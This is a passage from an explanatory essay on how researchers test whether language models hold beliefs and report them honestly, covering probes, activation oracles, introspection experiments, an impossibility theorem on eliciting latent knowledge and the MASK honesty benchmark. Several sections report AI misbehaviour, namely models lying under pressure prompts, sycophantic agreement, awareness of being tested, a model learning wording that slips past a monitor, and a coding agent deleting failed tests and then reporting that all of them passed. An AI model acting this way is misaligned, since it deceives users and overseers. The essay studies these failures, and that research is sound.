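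In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. GPT-4o's choices depended on its confidence in a regular way, but they did not follow the instruction. When its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%. At a threshold of 60%, it would usually have abstained, even though the instruction was to answer.

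### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of failure. Consider a model that states 15% and declines a bet at r = 9 because it always leaves a safety margin. The model acts against its stated belief by the standard used in both Pal and colleagues' study and the small-model study. Smolin and Wilder would estimate a higher switching point for that bet, predict the model's choices well and conclude that it acts on a coherent belief. The model would also pass in the medical study, provided its choices contained no extra information about the outcome. But a model that rounds its numbers would fail that study's strict test, while Smolin and Wilder's equations allow for some imprecision in every report.

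The studies also tested different models. Pal and colleagues used older ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the most severe contradictions in the training study came from small models answering without reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had every model reason first and found good agreement mainly in the most capable ones. Smolin and Wilder's results are therefore compatible with the failures reported in the other studies. Wilder also worked on the medical and training studies, so a test of recent models by an independent group would be valuable.

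Nobody has shown any of this for contested questions about AI risk. Smolin and Wilder's domains had hundreds of similar cases with different probabilities, and developers had little reason to train models to give a particular answer about a patient's kidneys. Human extinction is a single case, and developers may well have shaped how models talk about it. A bet on extinction would also be strange, since nobody could collect the winnings.

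An evaluator could ask the model for advice instead. Suppose a precaution would prevent the catastrophe, and failing to take it when needed would be 19 times as bad as taking it unnecessarily. A risk-neutral adviser who put the risk at 10% should recommend the precaution, because the threshold is 5%. If the ratio were 4, the threshold would be 20% and the adviser should recommend against it. At a ratio of 9, the threshold would be exactly 10%, so either recommendation would fit the estimate. A model that recommended the precaution at every ratio might believe the risk is higher than it stated, but it might also have learned that caution is the acceptable answer when the subject is extinction. The evaluator could help distinguish these explanations by giving the model the same ratios for an ordinary risk that it also puts at 10%.

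## Reading belief from internal activations

Estimates, rationales and choices are outputs, and a model could learn to make them agree without an underlying belief. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look for the belief in its activations. Probes have found information about accuracy that models' stated confidence left out, and the output of a probe on a forecasting model often changed with the forecast when the written reasoning did not. What such results show depends on how the researchers built the probe and what they compared it with.

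### Building a probe

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model takes a statement to be true might start by running the model on 2,000 statements and saving the activations at the last token of each, usually in several layers. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the activations at one token in one layer are typically a list h of about 4,000 numbers.

The evaluator then labels each statement true or false and trains the probe. A simple probe computes

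P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The term w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The weights also define a direction in activation space, and the further h lies along it, the higher the probability.

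With 4,000 weights and only 2,000 statements, a probe can almost always match its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. It should therefore be judged by its accuracy on new statements, ideally about new topics, because a probe trained and tested on statements about cities may have learned something that only works for cities. Training another probe on shuffled labels shows what score to expect by chance.

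The next step is a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the words of each statement but nothing from the model. Activations carry a lot of information about the text a network is processing, so a probe can succeed by detecting particular words. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence that the network computed anything beyond the wording.

Finally, the evaluator steers the activations along the probe's direction, from h to h + α × w, where α sets the strength, and checks whether the model's output changes as expected. Any large change to the activations can disrupt a network, so the evaluator should also try changes of the same size in random directions.

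### Present, used or believed

A probe that works on new data shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. If changing that information in the activations changes the output in the expected way, and random changes to the activations don't, that is evidence that the model uses the information, at least for that output.

A state that functions as a belief would also have to change when the model received relevant evidence, and guide the model's advice and bets as well as its stated answers. If an internal state encoded a model's 10% estimate of extinction risk, editing that state to encode 40% should lead the model to recommend precautions it had advised against.

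Another problem is that the labels record what is true, so wherever the model is mistaken, training pushes the probe away from what the model believes. Suppose the model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 statements. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would match only 900 of the labels. If another feature of the activations, such as whether a statement sounds like a textbook, matched 950, training would favor that feature because it predicts the labels better.

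A probe trained on statements labeled with the model's own answers would find what predicts those answers, whether or not they are sincere. To label the statements with the model's beliefs instead, the evaluator would already have to know what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) identifies the same obstacle for probes meant to detect deception.

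In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do without labels. They gave a model the same question with opposite answers and trained a probe to assign the two versions opposite values. If p₁ and p₂ are the probe's probabilities for the two versions, training minimizes

(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities sum to 1, and the second penalizes a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. The second term is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5.

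Nothing in the formula refers to truth or to the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann objected in 2023 that other properties, such as popular opinion, could satisfy it just as well. They also found that the method failed to generalize in basic ways.

### A signal that turned out to be in the words

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) applied nearly all of these steps to probes. The study collected 45,134 short medical claims from public sources, 20,611 of which had a grade for the strength of the evidence behind them (high, moderate, low or very low). It tested 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and trained a probe for each model on the activations at the last token of a claim.

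On 3,093 new claims, the probes had a median AUROC of 0.718, averaged over the four grades, compared with 0.448 for probes trained on shuffled labels. When asked to state the grade with no examples in the prompt, six models gave no usable answers, and the other 16 were right only 22.2% of the time. The rank correlation between stated and true grades was −0.03, compared with 0.34 for the probes. Adding eight graded examples to the prompt hardly helped.

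The abstract describes models that "carry an ordered evidence-strength signal they do not express", which comes close to saying that the models know how strong the evidence is but don't report it.

The text-only baseline undermines that reading. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and parts of words had an AUROC of 0.789, higher than the best of the 22 probes. Adding the activations to this classifier did not improve it for any model and lowered its AUROC by 0.056 on average. Well-supported and poorly supported claims evidently used different vocabulary, and the probes picked up some of that difference.

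Other checks support the same conclusion. When probes trained on two of the study's three grading systems were tested on the third, their AUROC fell to 0.520, about chance. The best probe came from the smallest model, which would be surprising if the probes were detecting medical judgment. On a set of claims where grade and truth were unrelated, the grade direction predicted truth no better than chance, so the probes weren't simply detecting truth either.

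The study then pushed the activations of six models along the grade direction and measured how certain the models' answers became, using the probabilities of words that express certainty. The effect was no greater than that of a random direction, and Tayebi Arasteh draws no causal conclusion from it. The study did not measure whether the stated grade changed, so it remains unknown whether the direction influences the grade a model states.

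The probes' median accuracy was 47%, slightly below the 48.5% that answering "low" every time would have achieved, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. The study compares the probes' accuracy with 25% for random guessing, which makes the comparison between the probes and the stated grades look more striking than it is. The AUROC and the rank correlation avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that the probes detected a signal.

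The models may also have answered poorly simply because they didn't know the answers, rather than because they failed to express what they knew. About 96% of the graded claims came from one database of clinical trials. The text of each claim reported what a trial had found, but the grade depended on how the trial's risk of bias ranked within that database. A model that read only the finding would have had to guess how carefully the researchers had run the trial.

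The results give readers good reason not to rely on the grades these models state. They also show that activations can help flag weakly supported claims, although the paper acknowledges that a simple text classifier does about as well. But the evidence shows only in a weak sense that the activations contain information about how well a claim is supported, and it does not show that the models use this information or that it amounts to a belief.

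An evaluator could make the same mistake with the worried expert. A probe might give a higher reading when the model answers as the expert than when the prompt is neutral, just because one prompt contains the word "worried". Before concluding that the model's internal estimate had risen, the evaluator would need to show that a classifier given only the prompts couldn't produce the same difference.

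### Asking another model to read the activations

A probe measures only the property its labels define. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Researchers save activations from the original model, insert them at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, and ask a question such as "Is this statement true?"

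The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the instructions the original model received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require predicting the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. In each case the correct answer comes from a text or its label. The oracle gets no examples in which a model is known to believe something different from what the text says.

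Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on models with known secrets. The first test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous method that used the model's internals. In another test, they trained models on facts about invented people and then gave them prompts containing only a person's name. Oracles for the open models recovered facts such as the person's favorite food about 14% of the time, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered them 35% of the time. Without the extra training, the rate for the open models was about 5%.

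Using invented people addresses a problem called *text inversion*, in which an oracle might reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and then answer the question itself, as any reader of the prompt could. Here the prompt didn't contain the answer, so the oracles must have recovered something the model had learned. Still, they were wrong most of the time, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle will often give an answer even when its confidence is low.

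In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the oracles' training data and supplied activations from more layers. The new oracles gave more specific answers but still frequently invented details. Oracles built on Qwen models also tended to answer "No" whatever the question. On one test of whether a model was flattering the user, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, yet its relative probabilities for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. An evaluator who read only such an oracle's answer about whether a model believed a claim could easily miss a signal in the probabilities.

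Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly helps identify which answers are more likely to be correct. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least 80% of ten samples agreed on it. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases passed the filter. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested four oracles and found that their stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether their answers were correct.

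Researchers have begun to ask oracles directly about beliefs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and presents the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favor the last one it reads. That control doesn't rule out text inversion, since the oracle might reconstruct a prompt that looks like a test and report its own judgment of the prompt. A stronger check would use two models that read the same prompt but had learned different things about whether it was a test.

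An activation oracle's failure to report a concept is also not good evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and an oracle being able to describe it.

*Natural language autoencoders* use reconstruction as a different form of validation. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards both for a close match. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain some real information but can also contain invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes that descriptions may reflect the describing model's prior knowledge.

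Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, reconstruct the original text from an activation and then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. This recovered the gist of a text up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best existing method. Readers can check the reconstruction, which makes invented content easier to spot. But because the method is designed to recover the original text, it is better suited to showing what a model has read than what it has concluded.

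### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a model's effect on its own later words instead of training a second model to interpret it. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. A *Jacobian* is a table showing how much each number in one list changes when each number in another changes slightly. For every layer, the researchers compute

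J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

over many positions in 1,000 texts. Here h_layer is the activation in that layer, and h_final is the activation in the last layer at the same or a later token. Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts is meant to isolate what the model could say if the occasion arose, rather than what it is about to say in one particular context.

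The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and validated the lens by changing activations. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. Replacing the soccer direction with the rugby direction made the model answer "Rugby". This success follows partly from how the lens is built, since it is derived from effects on output.

Their tests of unspoken reasoning are more informative. When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the models use these intermediate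 conclusions.

The lens also gives an example of information that a model has but doesn't always use. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage, gave it various tasks, and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when someone had inserted a French sentence. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so the readout alone could not have shown which tasks depended on it. The results were similar across eight passages.

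The altered model's answers fit French but its writing fits Spanish, so it is hard to say which language it believed the passage was in. On a dispositional account of belief, the model would be somewhere between the two beliefs. An evaluator who tested only the stated answer would have missed this conflict.

In another experiment, the model continued passages whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its lines in roughly the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear there when the researchers asked how long the lines were. The model can therefore use information that the lens doesn't show.

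The lens captures only a small part of what ordinary methods find. Gurnee and colleagues split the activations that represented a concept into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 5% of the time. A standard probe could read the concept accurately from the remainder, even though the remainder has little influence on what the model says. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the state behind a report.

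The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. It also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. If "extinction" and "ten" appeared together before an estimate, the model might be judging the risk to be 10%, recalling a survey, or preparing to output a number it had learned to give. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model.

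### Whether a model notices a change in its own state

Another approach is to ask the model about its activations. A model can learn to talk fluently about its thoughts from how people talk about theirs, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the activations first and then checked whether the model's report changed with them.

In one example, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a model's activations as it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He then told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might inject a "thought", added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. The model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded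 about 20% of the time, and the other models did worse.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- It is accurate.
- It is grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different report.
- Its cause is internal, and the model isn't just reading its own earlier output.
- It comes from a representation of the state as the model's own, rather than turning the state directly into words.

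A model that correctly calls itself a language model may fail the second criterion, because training could have taught it to say so. The last criterion is the hardest to test. If researchers push a model toward the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about" because that is a common way to answer, and then "love" because of the push. Asking whether it notices anything unusual is a better test, since the push toward "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey considers this indirect evidence and doesn't claim to have demonstrated that the model represents its own internal state.

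A second experiment shows that a grounded report can still be false. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also added a pattern representing "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on those activations, and this led it to claim a word it hadn't chosen.

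The successes justify only limited conclusions. The best models detected only 20% of the injected thoughts, even under favorable conditions. Detection rates also mean little without the rate of false alarms. If a model reported a thought in 20% of trials with an injection and 20% without, its "yes" would not indicate whether a thought had been injected, though naming the right concept still might. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model half the trials are controls, and it scores detecting a thought separately from identifying it.

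Leading questions can also produce reports. When Gurnee and colleagues began Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant", although they had not injected anything. The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question, so the word reflected something in the activations. When they injected "lightning" at that earlier point, the model reported lightning instead. This supports the view that some internal states shape such reports, but the researchers, not the model, had supplied the claim that it detected a thought.

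A model might also pass some of these tests by detecting unusual activations, without being able to report its ordinary states. Lindsey acknowledges that the mechanisms could be shallow and specialized, and that models never encounter injection in normal use. He also warns that the models embellish their reports. For example, Opus 4.1 described the injected pattern as "overly intense", and nothing in the experiment could verify that.

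A model that reliably detects injected concepts such as shouting might still be unable to report its credence in a proposition. The closest evidence so far that a model can do this comes from the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, in which changing the activations stored after an answer changed the model's stated confidence while the text stayed the same. This result meets the grounding criterion for confidence in an answer. To repeat the experiment for extinction risk, an evaluator would first have to find activations that carry the model's estimate and show that they do more than reflect the wording of the prompt.

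## Whether a model reports what it believes

Even if a model has a credence about human extinction from AI and can detect it, the model might state a different number. Its training may have rewarded another answer, the prompt may have assigned it a role, the user may have wanted to hear something else, or the model may have recognized that it was being tested.

### Truthfulness and honesty

An answer is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, and truthful if it matches the facts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a football referee who relies on his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time, to tell him whether a player is offside. If they wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee repeats it, his call is honest but not truthful.

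A second referee wrongly suspects that his linesmen take bribes. They report, correctly, that a player is onside, so he concludes that the player is offside and says so. He too is honest but not truthful. If he had repeated the linesmen's report just to avoid an argument, his call would have been truthful but dishonest.

Friedl and colleagues define honesty in terms of the speaker's best guess. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every alternative y′,

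P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | observations),

where P_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. This definition covers assertions, not probabilities. A model that puts the risk of extinction at 10% and one that puts it at 40% would both be honest if they answered "no" when asked whether AI will cause extinction. For estimates like those in Kauk's survey, honesty would have to mean stating the credence itself, and Friedl and colleagues accept that their definition would need to change for such questions.

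### Training on an evaluator's verdicts

In the paper's main example, developers train a model to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. They can check its answers about those measurements, but they also want to know whether the sun was shining, which the reports don't record. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the model may be able to infer it, perhaps better than the developers can. Training a capable model to answer such questions honestly is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano and colleagues described in 2021.

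Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent is honest exactly when it is truthful, provided its observations are enough to settle the question. This suggests rewarding true answers to make a model honest, but the reward comes from an evaluator, who may be wrong. Training may then produce an *evaluation simulator*, which answers a question about the weather with what it expects the evaluator to accept, rather than with its own best guess, as an honest agent would.

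Suppose the evaluator assumes that the sun shines on every dry day. The training data come from a place with no fog, where this is always true. The model is then used somewhere foggy, where the honest agent can recognize fog from cold, still, dry air.

| Days | Actual weather | Evaluator's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in training | Dry and sunny | Sun | Sun | Sun |
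| 40 in training | Wet and overcast | No sun | No sun | No sun |
| 50 in use | Dry and sunny | Sun | Sun | Sun |
| 30 in use | Wet and overcast | No sun | No sun | No sun |
| 20 in use | Dry and foggy | Sun | No sun | Sun |

Both agents score 100 out of 100 in training. In use, the honest agent is right on all 100 days and the simulator on only 80. But if the evaluator kept marking the answers, the simulator would score 100 and the honest agent 80, so the less accurate agent would get the higher score.

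Adding the foggy days to the training data, with the evaluator's mistaken verdicts, would make matters worse, because the simulator would then earn more reward. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that maximizes the reward is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, since an agent can't exploit mistakes it can't predict.

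Their impossibility theorem covers the more favorable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. It assumes that:

- training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess
- the evaluator is always right in the training situations but would be wrong in at least one other situation
- training is *indifferent* between agents that perform optimally in the training situations, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

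Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof uses much the same reasoning as the table. Both agents are optimal in training, so the feedback does not favor either one, and they differ only where the evaluator makes mistakes.

The framework also assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. An advanced AI system might have no concept matching the one in the question, in which case it is unclear what an honest answer would be. The result about predictable mistakes also requires that the agent's answers don't affect what it is asked about. Weather reports meet this condition, but a widely read estimate of AI risk might not, because it could change what developers do.

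### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that correct feedback on the training questions does not guarantee honesty when training doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another. It doesn't show that any existing model is dishonest, or how often training would produce a simulator. The abstract says that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior produces an honest agent with certainty. This is slightly stronger than the theorem because it omits the condition that training doesn't favor one of the agents.

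Real training algorithms may favor either the simulator or the honest model. In the weather example, an algorithm that tends to find simple rules would probably favor the simulator, because "dry means sunny" is simpler than a rule that recognizes fog. But if the verdicts came from hundreds of raters with different misconceptions, predicting those verdicts could be harder than learning about the weather, and the same algorithm could favor the honest model. Nobody knows which case better describes the training of large language models.

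A scoring rule such as the Brier score doesn't remove the problem. It gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only if the forecaster wants a good score, and developers need a model that stays honest when nobody is scoring it. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback to the model on methods that read its internal states. This would add information to training that the model's behavior alone doesn't provide, but only if the methods could identify what the model believed.

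Raters can't check a model's estimate of extinction risk, just as they can't check its answer to the sunshine question. A model that reports its own view and a model that predicts what raters will find reasonable could give the same answer to every question whose answer is known, and either could estimate extinction risk at 10%.

### Looking for contradictions under pressure

A more practical approach is to check whether a model contradicts itself when it has a reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) does this with 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each example pairs a proposition, such as "living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo", with a known answer.

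To establish the model's belief, B, the researchers ask neutrally about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief. They also give the model a *pressure prompt* that gives it a reason to say something false. For the mammoths, they might ask for a press release about the zoo's new exhibit. Another language model then extracts the claim, S, from the response. If S contradicts B, the response counts as a lie. On a sample of 150 examples, the automated results matched those based on human labels 86.4% of the time.

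Ren and colleagues use the true answer only to measure accuracy, so a model can be wrong and still count as honest. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). In a post announcing the benchmark, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers say they are confident only that honesty does not improve with scale.

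Part of the decline may come from how the benchmark scores models. The honesty score is

1 − P(lie),

so evasive answers and missing beliefs both count in the model's favor. Larger models more often gave consistent neutral answers, which gave them more opportunities to lie. A small model that contradicted itself in the neutral questions could not lie at all by this measure. In the comments on *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader proposed a revised score that ignores evasions and missing beliefs and compares only honest answers with lies. The researchers replied that an appendix to the paper already leaves out examples without a belief, though it keeps the evasions.

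In the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, giving it an honesty score of 73.4%. That score counts every case without a lie, but no model shown was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

Scores are now much higher. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, the listed scores range from 42.40% to 96.28%, based on 500 private examples. The top score has hardly changed since September 2025, when it was 96.13% on an earlier edition of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *MASK*. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to an Anthropic system card from 2026, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

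Scale Labs reports that about 25% to 35% of responses are evasive or come from models without a clear belief. The top model lies in 3.7% of all cases. If the same range holds for that model, it lies in 5% to 6% of the cases where it has a belief and takes a position.

A model's score on the same leaderboard can depend on its reasoning setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.27% without extended reasoning and 82.13% with it. But o3-mini's score fell as reasoning effort increased, from 49.73% at low effort to 48.93% at medium and 46.80% at high.

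The benchmark treats the answer a model gives in a neutral conversation as its belief. If training had taught a model to say that extinction risk is 10% regardless of what it believed, it could give that figure in both a neutral conversation and a press release, and the benchmark would count it as honest. A high score therefore shows that a model rarely contradicts its neutral answers, but not that it believes them.

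### Pressures on the report

Post-training can change what a model reports without changing what it knows. Ren and colleagues briefly trained two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, to move their activations toward those produced by prompts to be honest. The models' honesty scores rose by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. Adding only an instruction to be honest raised them by 12.2% and 8.8%. If such small changes can make reports more honest, post-training that rewards other qualities, such as pleasing the user, could presumably make them less honest.

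A model may also defer to the user. If a user asks why experts agree that AI poses no risk of extinction, a model that puts the risk at 10% might accept the premise and list reasons. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that, in tests, Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 76.0% and Haiku 4.5 56.7%. A news report, *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), gives 77.2% for Opus 4.7 and adds that expert testers found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". Anthropic says the later Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

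When a model accepts a false premise, its report differs from its belief only if it believes the premise is false. A model that doesn't know what experts think may accept the premise out of ignorance. An evaluator can check what the model believes by asking about the premise neutrally in a separate conversation, as MASK does.

Role-play is harder to interpret, because a character's statement may not be a report of what the model believes. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss a MASK prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. MASK would count this as a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation, and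 they compare it to an actor who says false things to an audience that knows they are fiction.

The secret service prompt belongs to a group of examples that make up 27% of the private test set. In these examples, the prompt supplies the fact, and the benchmark treats it as the model's belief without using neutral questions.

Ren and colleagues have some evidence that the contradictions are lies. After GPT-4o had responded to the pressure prompts, they tried to take it out of its role and asked whether its previous statement had been true. When evasive responses were excluded, its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This shows that GPT-4o could usually tell that a false statement was false. But a model that had only been playing a role could also do this once it was out of the role, so the result doesn't distinguish lying from role-play.

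A model that recognizes a test might answer more honestly than it would elsewhere, or it might treat the test as a game in which false statements do no harm. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether MASK prompts resembled ones they would likely receive from real users. All except Gemma judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a set of real prompts. When asked what job each prompt's author probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed AI researcher or engineer for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones.

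Those questions may themselves have led the models to notice that the prompts were artificial. Models sometimes say without being asked that they are being tested. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 did this more than Opus 4.7 and Mythos, though another Anthropic measure suggested the opposite. None of these results shows that awareness of being tested changed what a model reported. To check, an evaluator could put the same question in a realistic prompt and in an obvious test. If a model answered 30% in the realistic prompt and 10% in the test, the evaluator would know that the setting affected the answer, but not which number the model believed, if either.

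### When the prompt changes the belief

A contradiction between two conversations is a lie only if the model's belief is the same in both. Ren and colleagues therefore left out prompts that claim to present new evidence, but Smith and colleagues argue that a prompt can change a belief in less obvious ways.

Researchers told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. In a neutral conversation Gemini says it is Gemini, so by the logic of MASK, a claim to be Qwen would be a lie. But the researchers found it very hard to get the model to drop the claim without strong evidence or prompts close to jailbreaks. They suggest that the instruction had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was honest.

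The researchers think it unlikely that Gemini was only following instructions, because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and neither did telling it to pretend to be a much less plausible character. The model also almost always dropped the characters in MASK prompts and went back to being Gemini when told to stop role-playing and describe itself.

This comparison isn't conclusive. Many companies build products on other companies' models, so training could have taught Gemini to maintain a plausible identity that a company assigned to it. If so, the persistence would reflect a learned policy about what to say rather than a changed belief. The result does show that evaluators shouldn't assume a belief measured in one context survives in another.

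### Why deception detectors lack trustworthy labels

The same uncertainty affects tools meant to detect deception, such as probes on a model's activations. To test a detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive and examples they know to be honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough such examples for *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

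Some misleading behavior is just habit. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned that whining leads to playtime, without having any idea of what its owner believes. One could test this by checking whether the dog changes tactics when the owner is clearly skeptical.

A similar question arises for a model trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded it for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to conceal its reasons, or just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, given how narrow the training was, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

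A model may give a false answer deliberately without intending to deceive. In one test, a user claimed to be making a biological weapon and asked a multiple-choice question, requesting only a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. This disclosure makes it unlikely that the wrong answers were meant to fool the user.

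Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the labeling problem. The simplest is to look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to know what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. This approach would also miss deception by omission, such as a safety report that lists only the tests a model passed. MASK also misses such deception, because it counts only explicit false claims.

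Researchers could instead take labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But deception the model doesn't write down would get the label "honest". A detector trained on these labels might learn to recognize talk of deception, and researchers would have no labeled examples of silent deception to test it on. More capable models may be able to plan a deception without writing it out.

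A third option is to give a model a known belief by training it on invented documents that treat a false claim as true, and then to train it to deny the claim. This only works if the model believes the documents. Smith and colleagues cite Slocum and colleagues, who found that such training succeeded for some claims and failed for others, especially implausible ones. Checking this is harder once the model has learned to hide the belief, because asking about it no longer works. One solution is to use a belief that affects other behavior. For example, researchers have trained models to believe that the user is a particular gender and to conceal that belief, which still shapes the models' other responses.

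When a model acts as an agent, its actions are another kind of evidence because they can contradict its reports. If a coding agent deletes the tests its program failed and then reports that the program passed every test, its actions suggest that it had the information to report accurately. However, behavior outside controlled experiments usually has several possible explanations, including habits that training happened to reward. Current models may also not deceive strategically in such settings, which would leave researchers with no examples to label as strategic deception.

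The remaining option is to train a detector on simple cases, such as lies a model tells on instruction, and hope that it also works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't claim this would fail. But without trustworthy examples of strategic deception, developers couldn't tell how many cases the detector missed or how many of its alarms were false, so an alarm would give them little basis for delaying a model's release.

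## How evaluators word and support claims about belief

Developers have no reliable way to detect strategic deception when they decide whether to release a model. They describe their tests and findings in *system cards*, which they publish alongside new models. OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. Most claims in these documents are about what the models did, but how to interpret that behavior often depends on what the model believed, especially whether it thought it was being tested.

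### Claims from answers and actions

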